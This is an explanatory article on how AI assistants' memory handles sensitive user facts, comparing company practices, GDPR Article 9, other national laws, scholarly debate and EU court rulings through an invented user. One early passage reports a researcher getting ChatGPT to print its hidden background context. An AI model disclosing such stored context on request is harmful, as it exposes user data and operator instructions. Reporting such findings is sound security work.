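# Which user information an AI assistant should treat as sensitive

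## What it means for an assistant to treat a fact as sensitive

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it. Since 2024 the companies behind these assistants have added *memory*, which is information about a user that the assistant keeps from one conversation and can use in later ones. These companies also tell their assistants to handle some kinds of information, such as health information, with more care than others. Lawmakers had earlier made a similar distinction in Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has a closed list of "special categories" of personal data. People also have their own views about what they would rather not see repeated.

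A *category list* is a set of named kinds of information used to decide which rule applies to a fact. *Sensitive information* is whatever a law, a company or a person marks out for extra care, so its meaning depends on whose list is used. Extra care can also take different forms. An assistant might leave a fact out of its notes, keep it there but never bring it up, or use it in every relevant answer while hiding it from advertisers.

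### How a fact reaches a later reply

A language model on its own keeps nothing between conversations. Microsoft's *Memora*, a paper on a memory system for AI agents, describes current models as "effectively stateless". To make up for this, the application around the model gathers text each time a user sends a message. It collects the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any stored information that seems relevant, and the model processes all of it before replying. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, written for the law firm ZwillGen, compare this to handing the model its notes again and again. They separate three things that people tend to lump together as memory: what the model learned in training, which a chat almost never changes directly; the *context*, which is the text available to the model at that moment; and what the application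 stores for later.

Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* describes how a security researcher in 2025 got ChatGPT to print the background text it received with his messages. The printout contained numbered and dated notes ("The user lives in Seattle"), conclusions about him, each with a confidence rating, and technical details such as his screen size. It also included everything he had typed in roughly forty recent conversations, without ChatGPT's answers. The researcher acknowledged that models sometimes make such text up, but he checked the findings on two accounts.

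According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, and it usually needed a strong cue, such as the word "remember", to save one. In April 2025 the company added a background process that reviews many past chats and writes a summary of the user, and in June 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory system on that process. The newer version also updates what it has written, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note about a past trip once July is over. Claude, by contrast, saves short entries by topic during the conversation and keeps a separate memory for each project, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It can also search old chats for paid users who ask.

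An assistant can learn facts that the user never typed into a chat. ChatGPT can draw on a user's stored files and on connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and Gemini can connect to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes how its author needed his number plate at a tyre shop. He had not told Gemini the number, but Gemini read it from a photograph of his van in his photo library.

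Users seldom choose what an assistant saves from their chats. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 saved ChatGPT memories from people who had donated their data, and found requests to remember behind only 4% of them. They searched for words like "remember" and "store", so they will have missed requests phrased differently. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Kiran Garimella used a language model to label a larger set of 12,112 memories from 766 users, and found signs of an explicit request in 0.6%. Both studies cover the older saved notes, not the newer summaries, which depend even less on user requests.

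Garimella also explains why the notes, which condense the chats into a few lines, deserve separate attention even though the company already has the full text. A detail that somebody gave while asking for dinner ideas can affect a later answer about work or money, and deleting the original chat does not necessarily delete the note.

### Six facts about one user

The running example is an invented user named Adam. He has used the same assistant for a year and has connected his email and calendar to it. In that time, the assistant has had access to six facts about him.

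| The fact | How it reached the assistant |
|---|---|
| He has coeliac disease, an immune reaction to the gluten in wheat, barley and rye | He says so when asking for recipes |
| He orders from a halal butcher, who sells meat prepared under Islamic rules | The receipts are in his email |
| He mentions his husband's name | He types it while planning a birthday dinner |
| He has missed two rent payments | He uploads his landlord's letter and asks for help with an answer |
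| He attends trade union meetings | They are in his calendar |
| He says he feels like a failure at work | He types it late one evening while rewriting his CV |

All six are *personal data*, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. His shoe size is also personal data, if the assistant has it. Because the term is so wide, we can't tell much about how delicate a fact is from knowing that it is personal data.

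An *identifier* is information that picks out a person or an account, such as a name, a passport number or a phone number. The husband's name is an identifier, and he may never have used the assistant or agreed to anything. In Garimella's collection, 703 memories, close to 6%, held identifying details of people other than the user.

If the assistant concludes from the butcher's receipts that Adam is a Muslim, that conclusion is an *inferred attribute*, a characteristic the user did not state but that somebody or something has concluded, rightly or wrongly, from other facts. The receipts are a *proxy*, an ordinary fact that correlates with a sensitive attribute and can stand in for it. Adam may be a Muslim, or he may be cooking for a husband who is, or he may just like the lamb. A proxy can also affect how a user is treated without anybody drawing the conclusion. Software that chose Adam's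 recipes or advertisements by where he buys meat would treat most customers of halal butchers alike, even if the word "Muslim" appeared nowhere in its records.

### Where a category can change what happens

After Adam types a remark, a list of sensitive categories could affect at least seven things: saving the remark, drawing inferences from it, recalling it, telling a third party, tailoring an answer, advertising and training.

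Saving comes first. At this stage, a *memory filter*, which is an instruction or classifier, decides whether a fact may enter memory. Anthropic, for instance, keeps certain topics out of Claude's memory unless the user switches them on. A filter can also depend on a fact's source instead of its topic. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, some "sensitive sources" among ChatGPT's connected apps can block new memories. A filter cannot delete the original remark, however. If Claude declines to save the coeliac disease, the old chat still contains it, and a search of past chats could retrieve it.

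A rule about what an assistant may save does not by itself limit what it may infer. Google says that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, though it will discuss that data when the user asks. It is more careful not to guess, partly because guesses can be wrong. One person in the study by Dash and colleagues asked for bands like Nirvana, and the assistant saved a note that the person likes Nirvana. Google gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photographs from a golf course. Gemini might conclude that the parent loves golf, when the parent actually loves their son, who plays it. Neither mistake does much damage. Loomba and Leong imagine a worse one: a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who likes sponge cake, and the memory system concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. An inference like that about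 Adam would replace a true fact about his health with a false one.

An assistant that remembers a sensitive fact also has to judge when to mention it. Suppose the assistant has saved Adam's remark about feeling like a failure, and a month later he asks for help with a presentation while a colleague looks over his shoulder. Even if the remark is stored securely, he may not want it to appear on the screen. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references to a fact but doesn't delete its source. To remove the information, Google tells Gemini users to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from, because either one could supply it again. However, OpenAI still makes limited use of context in "rare, high-risk situations", even when memory is off. Adam's remark falls well short of that, but if he had said something graver about his state of mind, extra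 care might well mean paying it more attention.

An assistant may also share user information with other companies on the user's behalf. ChatGPT may send a connected app relevant parts of a conversation, and relevant memories where permissions allow, and the app's provider then handles them under its own terms. Web searches can also include remembered facts. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants. ChatGPT may include both the diet and the city in the query it sends to an outside search company, but the query contains no account information or IP address. For Adam, the query might be "gluten-free restaurants" plus the name of his city, from which the search company would learn little more than that someone there avoids gluten. For a restaurant booking, ChatGPT may ask permission to give the restaurant service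 a name and email address, and a note about the diet sent with the name would then be linked to Adam. Extra care here could mean asking first, or leaving out either the name or the diet.

An assistant can do harm if it is too cautious about using sensitive facts to tailor its answers. OpenAI tests its memory partly by checking whether a user who has said "I'm vegetarian" later gets vegetarian suggestions when asking for meal ideas, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* uses a gluten allergy as its example of a sensitive fact that some users will want remembered. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), Wadsworth Kaplan describes asking ChatGPT which vaccinations to get before a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT suggested five, based on lab results uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. This is a single anecdote, but it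 shows how remembered health information can improve an answer, and an assistant that ignored Adam's coeliac disease to protect his privacy could give him a recipe with barley in it. It is harder to judge whether the assistant should use his missed rent. If he asks about holidays and gets only the cheapest ones, the assistant has either been considerate or made a decision for him, and he may not know that the rent affected the answer.

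In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on its cheaper plans in the United States. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes several protections. Advertisers receive only aggregate figures, such as total views and clicks, and no advertisement may appear near a conversation about personal health, mental health or politics. With personalisation on, however, past chats and memory can help to select the advertisement. If Adam discusses his illness in a chat, the placement rule keeps advertisements away from that chat, but it does not by itself settle whether his illness may influence the advertisements he sees next to a chat about holidays. That would require a rule about which facts the selection system may use.

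Finally, companies limit which user data they use to train their models. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information for training unless the user switches the setting off, but it treats some sources more strictly. It does not train its foundation models on data it receives through connected health accounts, though conversations that refer to that data may still be used to improve them, depending on the settings. OpenAI also keeps data taken directly from a connected Gmail account out of general training and advertising, except for what the user pastes into the chat and what appears in ChatGPT's response. The butcher's receipt therefore has that protection while it sits in the inbox, but may lose it once ChatGPT quotes it in an answer. Google's rules vary by product. Gemini does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, but Google may train generative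 models on data from content apps that people connect to its Search services.

Which of Adam's facts ought to get special handling, and from whom, depends on the lists of what counts as sensitive. There are three kinds to compare: the ones companies write for their assistants, the ones in data protection law, and the ones people would draw up for themselves. The questions are whether the assistants' categories match those of the law and of ordinary people, and what follows where they don't. If they don't match, the assistant might treat something Adam would hate to see repeated as no more sensitive than his preferred font, or it might refuse to keep the one fact he is tired of explaining. Some differences may be sensible, since a list that works well for deciding what to save need not be the right list for deciding what may be used to shape an advertisement.

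## Which facts the law lists as sensitive

The European list of sensitive facts goes back at least to 1981, when governments were worried about computers that held payrolls, social security records and medical files. The *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), known as Convention 108, is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Article 6 lists racial origin, political opinions, religious or other beliefs, health, sexual life and criminal convictions. Computers may process such data only where a country's own law provides "appropriate safeguards", which each country works out for itself.

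The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) acknowledges that any such list is weak because the risk of harm generally depends "not on the contents of the data but on the context". It makes an exception for a few categories where processing is likely to encroach on people's rights in itself. The convention lists the ones that every member state already considered especially sensitive.

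The 1981 list was therefore a common minimum, which explains some of its gaps. Countries could add their own categories. Trade union membership is missing because some countries saw it as a privacy risk in itself, while others were concerned only where it was closely tied to politics or religion. Facts about money are also missing, although the same report mentions employment and consumer credit among the interests that careless data processing can damage.

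The experts interpreted the categories broadly. "Health" included a person's past, present and future condition, physical or mental, as well as the misuse of alcohol or drugs, and it covered healthy people as well as sick ones. "Beliefs" included the activities that result from them. Under that interpretation, a record that someone attends a mosque every Friday is on the list, just like a record of their faith.

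The European Parliament and Council's *European Data Protection Directive* (1995) set out the EU's own list, which added ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. It moved criminal convictions to a separate paragraph, which generally allowed processing only under official control or with specific safeguards in national law. The directive also required each country to set conditions for using national identification numbers, so at least one identifier already had its own rule, apart from the sensitive categories. The larger change was that member states now had to prohibit the processing of listed data by default, and anyone who wanted to process it needed an exception.

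The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and kept that structure. Its Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, covers:

- data revealing a person's racial or ethnic origin, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs or membership of a trade union
- genetic data
- biometric data, when somebody processes it to identify a person uniquely
- data concerning health
- data concerning a person's sex life or sexual orientation

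Since 1995, the list has added genetic data, biometric data and an explicit mention of sexual orientation. Criminal records again have their own article, Article 10, and are not special category data in the strict sense. Under the condition attached to biometric data, the list covers a template that face recognition software makes from a photograph of Adam to identify him, but not the ordinary photograph itself.

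The first item on the list covers data *revealing* certain things about a person, while the items on health and sex life cover data *concerning* those subjects. "Revealing" clearly covers more than a direct statement such as "I am a Muslim", and the EU's Court of Justice has held that data can count even if it reveals something only indirectly. How far this extends is disputed.

### Why these facts and not others

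The GDPR's official reason for its list is that the data are "particularly sensitive in relation to fundamental rights and freedoms". This wording comes from Recital 51, one of the numbered explanations that precede the law's articles, as reproduced in *Article 9 GDPR. Processing of special categories of personal data*, an annotated copy of the law. The Council of Europe was more specific when it modernised Convention 108 in 2018. Its explanatory report mentions the risk of discrimination, injury to a person's dignity or physical integrity, intrusion into the most intimate parts of life, and damage to the presumption of innocence.

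Discrimination explains more of the list than anything else. Employers, landlords and governments have punished people for their race, religion, politics and union membership. Intimacy better explains why sex life is listed, and criminal records have special rules because of the presumption of innocence. Genetic data raises a further problem because one person's sample can reveal facts about their relatives.

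The reason the law lists a fact as sensitive affects what an assistant would have to do. Keeping Adam's religion from other people would be enough to spare him embarrassment. To prevent discrimination, the assistant would also have to be careful how it uses the fact, even in conversations nobody else will see.

The 2018 report also returns to the drafters' earlier point about context, with examples in which the same information is sensitive or not depending on why it is processed. A company that uses employees' surnames to run its payroll is normally not processing sensitive data. If it uses those surnames to work out who belongs to which ethnic group or religion, it is. A photograph of somebody with a broken leg becomes health data only when the processing is based on what the picture shows about that person's health.

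### What happens to a listed fact

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to process any personal data. An assistant's maker will usually rely on the ground that the processing is necessary for its contract with the user, or that it serves the company's legitimate interests and the user's interests do not outweigh them. Neither ground is an exception to the ban in Article 9. The company's contract with Adam is enough for it to remember that he likes short answers, but to remember his coeliac disease it also needs an Article 9 exception.

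There are ten, which Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* summarises:

- explicit consent
- duties under employment and social security law
- somebody's vital interests
- the internal activities of certain non-profit bodies
- data that the person has "manifestly" made public
- legal claims
- substantial public interest
- health or social care
- public health
- archives, research and statistics

The GDPR's exceptions to its ban on processing sensitive data broadly repeat those in the 1995 Data Protection Directive, with more room for healthcare, according to *Sensitive data and lawful processing*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird. Individual countries may add their own conditions for genetic, biometric and health data.

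Lawmakers wrote most of these exceptions for employers, hospitals, churches and public bodies, and they do not fit a general-purpose assistant well. The care exception depends on a professional bound to secrecy. The vital-interests exception applies when the person is physically or legally unable to consent, for example because they are unconscious, so it would not cover a worried user who can write coherently.

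That leaves explicit consent as the realistic legal ground for most of what an assistant remembers. Consent has to be for specified purposes. When Adam types that he has coeliac disease, he shows that he wants a recipe without gluten, but he probably isn't agreeing to have the illness stored for a year and used in answers on other subjects. A switch that names health as a topic and explains what the company will do with the information comes closer to meeting the requirement. Anthropic's opt-in for certain memory topics works roughly this way, though the company may have had other reasons for it.

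The exception for public data covers only facts that the person concerned made public. If Adam kept a public blog about living without gluten, the exception could cover what he posted there. It would not cover a private chat, his inbox, or the news if his sister had posted it for him.

Consent also has to come from the person the facts are about, so Adam can't consent to the processing of facts about his husband. The GDPR exempts individuals who keep notes about their friends and relatives as a purely personal activity, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the means of keeping those notes.

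A company that processes special category data on a large scale must first assess the risks in writing and appoint a data protection officer. It may not base a significant, fully automated decision on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Even then, the company must have safeguards in place.

The law still protects facts that are not on the list. The company must collect them for a stated purpose, keep no more than it needs, keep them accurate and delete them in time. These duties apply equally to Adam's missed rent and his illness, but the ban applies only to his illness.

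### How other countries draw the line

The California Consumer Privacy Act lists more kinds of information as sensitive than the GDPR does, but its rule for handling them is weaker. At the start of 2026, its "sensitive personal information" included most of the European categories, though not political opinions. It also included government identification numbers, precise location, the login or card details that give access to an account, and the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages, unless the company is the intended recipient. California added citizenship and immigration status in 2024 and neural data (measurements of nervous system activity) in 2025. Since January 2026, the state's regulations have also classed as sensitive the data of consumers whom a company knows to be under 16.

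Companies in California may process all of this information without asking first, but a consumer can tell a company to limit its use, broadly to what an average person would expect of the service. This right does not apply to information that the company collects or processes without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the consumer. It may therefore not apply when an assistant reads Adam's email only to find a delivery date, but it does apply when an assistant reads the same email to build a profile of him.

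Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers only "consumer health data", which it defines in detail. The term means information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health. It includes precise location that could reasonably indicate an attempt to get health services. It also expressly includes health information that a company derives, by machine learning or any other means, from facts with no obvious connection to health. A company needs the person's consent to collect such data beyond what it needs to provide something the person has requested, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it.

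Article 28 of China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) defines sensitive information as information whose leak or misuse could easily injure a person's dignity or endanger the person or their property. Its examples include biometric data, religious belief, "specific identities", medical health, financial accounts, a person's movements, and any data about children under 14. To handle this information, companies need a specific purpose, a real necessity and strict safeguards. If they rely on consent, they must get separate consent. GB/T 45574-2025, a recommended national standard that took effect in November 2025, adds a more detailed catalogue, including credit information, criminal records and sexual orientation, but does not replace the law's definition.

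India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) has no sensitive class of data. A 2019 bill had one that included financial data and caste or tribe, but the Act applies the same basic rules to all digital personal data. Sensitivity matters only when the government decides which companies should carry heavier duties. It may then consider the "volume and sensitivity" of the data they handle. Children under 18 have separate protection, including a general ban on tracking them or aiming advertisements at them.

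The table shows how these laws classify the kinds of information they differ on most, with health at the top for comparison. "No" means only that the law doesn't class the information as sensitive. The law's ordinary rules may still apply.

| Kind of information | EU | California | Washington | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finances | No | Details that give access to an account | No | Financial accounts; credit information in the 2025 standard | No |
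| Precise location | No | Yes | Where it suggests a search for health services | Yes, as a person's movements | No |
| Message contents | No | Yes, unless the company is the intended recipient | No | Not named in the law | No |
| Immigration status | No | Yes | No | Not named in the law | No |
| Criminal records | Separate rule, Article 10 | No | No | In the 2025 standard | No |
| Children's data | Separate rules on consent | Under 16, where the company knows | No | Under 14 | Separate rules, under 18 |
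| Neural data | Not by name | Yes | Not by name | Not named in the law | No |
| Union membership | Yes | Yes | No | Not named in the law | No |

The four laws with a sensitive class all include health, but their lists otherwise differ, partly because they guard against different harms. The European list is mainly meant to prevent discrimination, so it includes union membership and leaves out bank details. California's entry on finances is meant to prevent theft, so it covers a card number combined with the code needed to use it, but not a record of debt. A company that operates in all five places could adopt the longest list everywhere, but it would still have to decide how to handle the information on it, since the same entry leads to a ban in one place and an opt-out in another.

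### Where Adam's six facts fall

| The fact | EU list | California list |
|---|---|---|
| He has coeliac disease | Yes, as health data | Yes, as health information the company collects and analyses |
| He orders from a halal butcher | Open: do the receipts reveal his religion? | Yes, as the contents of his email; open as to religion |
| He mentions his husband's name | Open: does it reveal his sexual orientation? | Open, for the same reason |
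| He has missed two rent payments | No | Probably not |
| He attends trade union meetings | Yes, as union membership | Yes, as union membership |
| He says he feels like a failure at work | Probably not | Probably not |

Coeliac disease is easy to classify as sensitive, and the union meetings are nearly as easy. A journalist or guest speaker might attend a meeting without being a member, but a calendar full of branch meetings reveals membership about as plainly as a membership card would.

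Whether the butcher's receipts count as sensitive depends on how a law defines its list. In Europe, they count only if they reveal a religion. In California, they count because they are in Adam's inbox and the butcher was not writing to the assistant's maker. If Adam had mentioned the butcher in the chat instead, that rule would not cover what he wrote, because he would be writing to the assistant.

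Neither list includes Adam's rent debt, although a new landlord who learned of it might well turn him away. There is a small doubt about the landlord's letter, because California lists the contents of mail. But Adam uploaded the letter himself and asked for help with it, so a company could reasonably argue that it was the intended recipient of what he sent.

It is hard to say whether Adam's remark about feeling like a failure counts as health information. "Health" includes mental health, and the drafters in 1981 meant it to be broad, but feeling bad one evening while working on a CV is not an illness. If Adam had written that he was depressed and taking medication, both lists would cover the remark. A filter has to draw the line somewhere between these two remarks, and neither list specifies where.

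### The argument over having lists at all

Paul Ohm, an American law professor, wrote an influential criticism of these lists, though he wanted to keep them. In *Sensitive Information* (2015), Ohm surveyed dozens of privacy laws and found very little theory behind the idea of sensitive information. Legislators kept naming categories without working out what they had in common. Ohm drew four considerations from these laws: whether information can lead to harm, how probable that harm is, whether people share the information in confidential relationships, and whether most people have the concern. He proposed deciding what to list by asking who might misuse a database and how, a method borrowed from computer security. One result was a case for stronger protection of precise location.

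Daniel Solove, another American privacy scholar, would abandon the lists. *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) argues that what matters is how data is used and the harm or risk that results, rather than the nature of the data. Under a list, Adam's coeliac disease gets extra protection even when the assistant is only choosing a pasta recipe, while his missed rent gets none even when it could lose him a flat. Solove also argues that inference undermines the lists, because software can work out listed characteristics from ordinary facts such as purchases and places visited. If the law counts those facts as sensitive, nearly all personal data ends up on the list, and if it doesn't, companies can get around the list. Solove would instead make the strictness of the rule depend on the harm and risk involved.

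This is a strong argument, and the drafters of 1981 had conceded its main premise, but a list has practical advantages. A rule based on harm requires somebody to estimate the harm beforehand, and in most cases that would be the company, which has an interest in finding it small. Under a list, a regulator has to show that the data concerned health and that no exception applied, but does not have to prove what would have happened to Adam. Engineers also need to know in advance what their system must do, and it is much simpler to tell a memory filter to leave out health conditions than to have it estimate the possible consequences of each remark.

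China's experience gives this reply some support. Its law defines sensitive information by harm, as Solove's approach might suggest, but the legislators included examples from the start, and a standard with a fuller list followed four years later. People who have to apply a test of harm evidently find a list useful. China is only one country, though, and its list illustrates a test of harm without replacing it, which Solove could probably accept.

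Solove can answer that the list is less predictable than it seems, because nobody can say with confidence which ordinary facts "reveal" a listed one. In Adam's case, the European list is reasonably clear about four facts and unclear about two. That is better than Solove's criticism might suggest, but the two unclear facts concern Adam's religion and sexual orientation, where a mistake could hurt him most.

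The other reply is that a list can express the principle that certain characteristics should not ordinarily be a basis for sorting people, whether or not anyone can show a loss in a given case. Suppose an assistant gave Muslim users slightly different financial advice from everyone else, and no user ended up measurably poorer. A regulator who looked only for harm, narrowly defined, might have nothing to object to, but many people would still object. However, a country can express the same principle through discrimination law, and restricting the processing of a fact prevents unfair treatment only indirectly. The restriction can even make unfair treatment harder to prevent, since a company may need the same data to check its system for bias. EU law has had a specific legal basis for such checks in force since July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special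 categories of personal data for bias detection*.

Lists seem worth keeping because they make a company find a justification before it handles certain facts. They are a poor guide to everything else about a person that might matter. The GDPR already partly combines the two approaches, with a ban for the listed facts and general duties for all the others. Problems are more likely when a designer copies the list into an assistant but leaves out the general duties, since those duties are the only protection the GDPR gives to a fact like Adam's missed rent.

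### How regulators apply the list to assistants

Two European regulators addressed AI assistants directly in the second half of 2026. In France, the data protection authority (CNIL) and an advisory council on AI and digital technology (CIANum) published a joint note on *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks across several services with some autonomy. Their note, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), repeats the Article 9 list unchanged and proposes no new categories. It warns that agents may process large volumes of data, including data of the listed kinds.

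Most of the French note is about the general duties and how badly they fit a system of this kind. An agent with access to somebody's email, calendar and documents may consult all of it to answer one request, including much that the request didn't need. For example, an agent that opens Adam's calendar to find a free afternoon will also see his union meetings. The agent may then copy what it found into several separate memories or pass it to outside services. If the user deletes a sensitive file from a shared folder, it can be hard to tell whether copies remain in any of those memories. The agent can also combine sources to deduce more and more about the user's private life and use those conclusions in later tasks, sometimes without making this explicit.

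CNIL and CIANum suggest mostly technical remedies, which do not depend on sorting facts into categories. Each agent would have its own memory, with no automatic access to the others'. Memories could be small, with entries that expire, and a user could keep separate sessions for separate purposes. Users should also have more control over which data an agent can reach, especially sensitive data. If assistants worked this way, Adam's union meetings would be safer in a calendar that the recipe assistant could not open, whether or not any filter recognised them as union data. The two bodies also suggest that the board of EU data protection authorities write recommendations specifically for agents.

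Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads the supervision of a number of global technology companies for the whole EU, has gone further, at least on training. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026), it disclosed that several companies had planned to train AI models on data extracted from users' private messages through agents and similar tools. After what it calls extensive engagement, those companies committed not to. The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion and incompatible with the GDPR. One of its concerns is that people who correspond with a user, as Adam's husband and butcher do with him, are unlikely to know that an agent is reading the messages.

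The Commission took a more conditional position on special category data, which companies may not use for training "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". Several companies have promised not to use it, and talks continue. The Commission's firmest position was therefore on private messages, which are on California's list but not the EU's. It based that position on where the data came from and who else was affected, rather than on a category. This partly supports the critics of lists, but the Commission needed direct talks with the companies to get there, and few authorities can do that for every kind of data.

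The Irish statement is also limited to training. It does not settle whether an assistant may remember Adam's illness, mention it in a later conversation or use it to choose an advertisement. The Data Protection Commission said it would keep assessing other issues connected with agents.

The law may change before these questions are answered. The European Commission's proposed "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, includes a further exception to the ban, Article 9(2)(k), for AI training (ztfr.eu, *The Digital Omnibus and AI*). National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) and to state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and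 run AI systems (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). That ground would help a company with ordinary data but would not lift the ban on special category data, so an exception in Article 9 would matter more to a company that wanted to train on what its users say about their health. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow.

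## When an ordinary fact counts as sensitive because of what it reveals

Two of Adam's six facts, his husband's name and his orders from a halal butcher, were hard to place on the European list. Neither is a direct statement of his sexual orientation or religion, but anyone who saw them could make a fair guess. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on facts like these four times between 2022 and 2024. None of the cases involved an AI assistant, but they matter for assistants because courts and regulators throughout the EU have to follow the Court's reading of the GDPR.

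Each ruling began when a national court paused its own case to ask the CJEU what the law means. The CJEU answers and sends the case back, so it often leaves the national judges to check the facts.

### A spouse's name on a public website

The CJEU case *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a man, referred to as OT, who ran a publicly funded environmental organisation in Lithuania. To prevent corruption, Lithuanian law required people in such posts to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and required the Chief Official Ethics Commission to publish much of each declaration online. OT never filed a declaration. When the commission found him in breach of the law, he went to court, arguing that publication would intrude on his private life and on that of anyone he had to name. The Lithuanian judges shared this concern, since a partner's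 name can reveal that someone lives with a person of the same sex.

Lithuanian law already protected certain categories of information. It left membership in political parties and trade unions out of the declaration, and it barred the commission from publishing "special personal data", which included data on a person's sex life. But lists of such categories don't include a spouse's name, so the commission would have published it online with the rest of the declaration.

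The GDPR refers to data "revealing" religion but data "concerning" sexual orientation, and this difference was an argument for leaving the name unprotected. An Advocate General, one of the officials who advise the Court, had noted that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. The judges rejected this distinction, pointing out that the GDPR defines data concerning health as data that reveal something about a person's health, and that a narrow reading would weaken the protection. Publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation therefore counts as processing special category data.

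The Court also doubted that the commission needed to publish the name. The commission could have written "spouse" or "partner" and listed the relevant business interests, which would have helped fight corruption just as well. An assistant's designers could use the same idea. To help Adam with a birthday dinner next year, the assistant needs to remember that his partner's birthday is in May, but perhaps not that his partner is a man.

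The law firm Van Bael & Bellis pointed out in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that, under the ruling, a company that deletes the listed categories from its database may still fall under Article 9. The company also has to check whether its system uses proxies for the deleted facts or infers them again, which is especially hard to rule out with machine learning.

### Visits to websites and apps

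*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) extended the reasoning from a government website to a company's internal records. In 2019 Germany's competition authority had objected to how Meta, the owner of Facebook, tracked its users across other companies' sites and apps. Meta collected data about their visits through cookies and buttons built into those sites and apps, linked the data to their Facebook accounts and used the linked data. A German court asked whether this was processing of special category data when the site or app related to a subject on the list.

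The CJEU held that data about a user's visits to websites counted as sensitive if processing it could reveal information in a category the GDPR specially protects, whether about the user or anyone else. It made no difference whether the information was correct or whether Meta was trying to obtain it. "In certain cases", a visit could be enough even if the user didn't register or order anything. The Court left the German judges to decide whether Meta's data could in fact reveal such information.

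Meta also could not easily rely on the exception for facts that people have made public. Visiting a website does not make the visit public, and a click on a "Like" button falls under the exception only if the user has deliberately chosen to show it to an unlimited number of people.

Under the same judgment, the ban can extend to ordinary data collected in one batch with sensitive data. If the company cannot separate the two when it collects them, the ban covers any batch containing "at least one sensitive data item" in full, unless an exception applies.

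The Court also thought that Meta did not need to personalise what it showed people in order to fulfil its contract with them, because they could use the social network without personalisation. This finding concerns the ordinary legal grounds rather than Article 9, and the German court still had to verify it. An assistant with a memory that users can switch off looks similar, so its maker might have trouble showing that the memory is necessary for the contract.

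### Medicines ordered online

In the CJEU case *ND v DR* (2024), which lawyers usually call *Lindenapotheke* after the pharmacy, a German pharmacist had been selling medicines through Amazon since 2017, and a competing pharmacist sued to stop him. Only pharmacies may sell these medicines, but many of them need no prescription. Customers entered a name, a delivery address and product details to order one. The competitor argued that this was health data and that the pharmacy had not asked for proper consent. The German judges were unsure whether it was health data, partly because a customer might be buying for someone else.

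In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2024), the Advocate General advised the Court that data from an online order for pharmacy-only medicines was not health data, because such an order supports only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about anybody's health. The Court ruled that it was health data. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* treats the ruling as confirmation of the broad reading of the term.

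According to the CJEU, data counts as sensitive if it can reveal something about a person's health through "collation or deduction". An order for medicine does that by linking the medicine and its use to an identifiable person. The Court required only a certain degree of probability that the customer will take the medicine. If it is for somebody else, the order may reveal something about that person's health instead, for example when the parcel goes to their home. The Court also refused to distinguish between types of medicine, so an order for hay fever tablets gets the same protection as an order for medicine that treats a more serious illness.

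The Court noted that an online pharmacy can still process the orders if the customer explicitly consents, or if the processing is necessary for healthcare and meets the conditions of that exception.

### A remark on a public stage

On the same day, 4 October 2024, the Court decided a case that the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems had brought against Meta. Schrems had said at a panel discussion in Vienna in 2019 that he is gay, but according to the law firm Chrysostomides, he had never mentioned it on his Facebook profile. According to the legal site datenrecht.ch, Meta had collected data about his visits to other companies' websites, including some for a gay audience, and he received ads aimed at gay people. The Austrian judges asked whether his public remark allowed Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation.

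The CJEU answered no in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024). The panel was open to the public, and the organisers streamed it and later posted a recording, so Schrems may well have made his statement public in the legal sense. If he did, the exception covers only that statement. Similarly, if Adam blogged publicly about his coeliac disease, that would not entitle an assistant's maker to search his shopping for other information about the illness.

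The Court's other answer applies to all personal data, even Adam's missed rent payments. A company may not combine and analyse everything it has about a person for targeted advertising without a time limit or any distinction between types of data.

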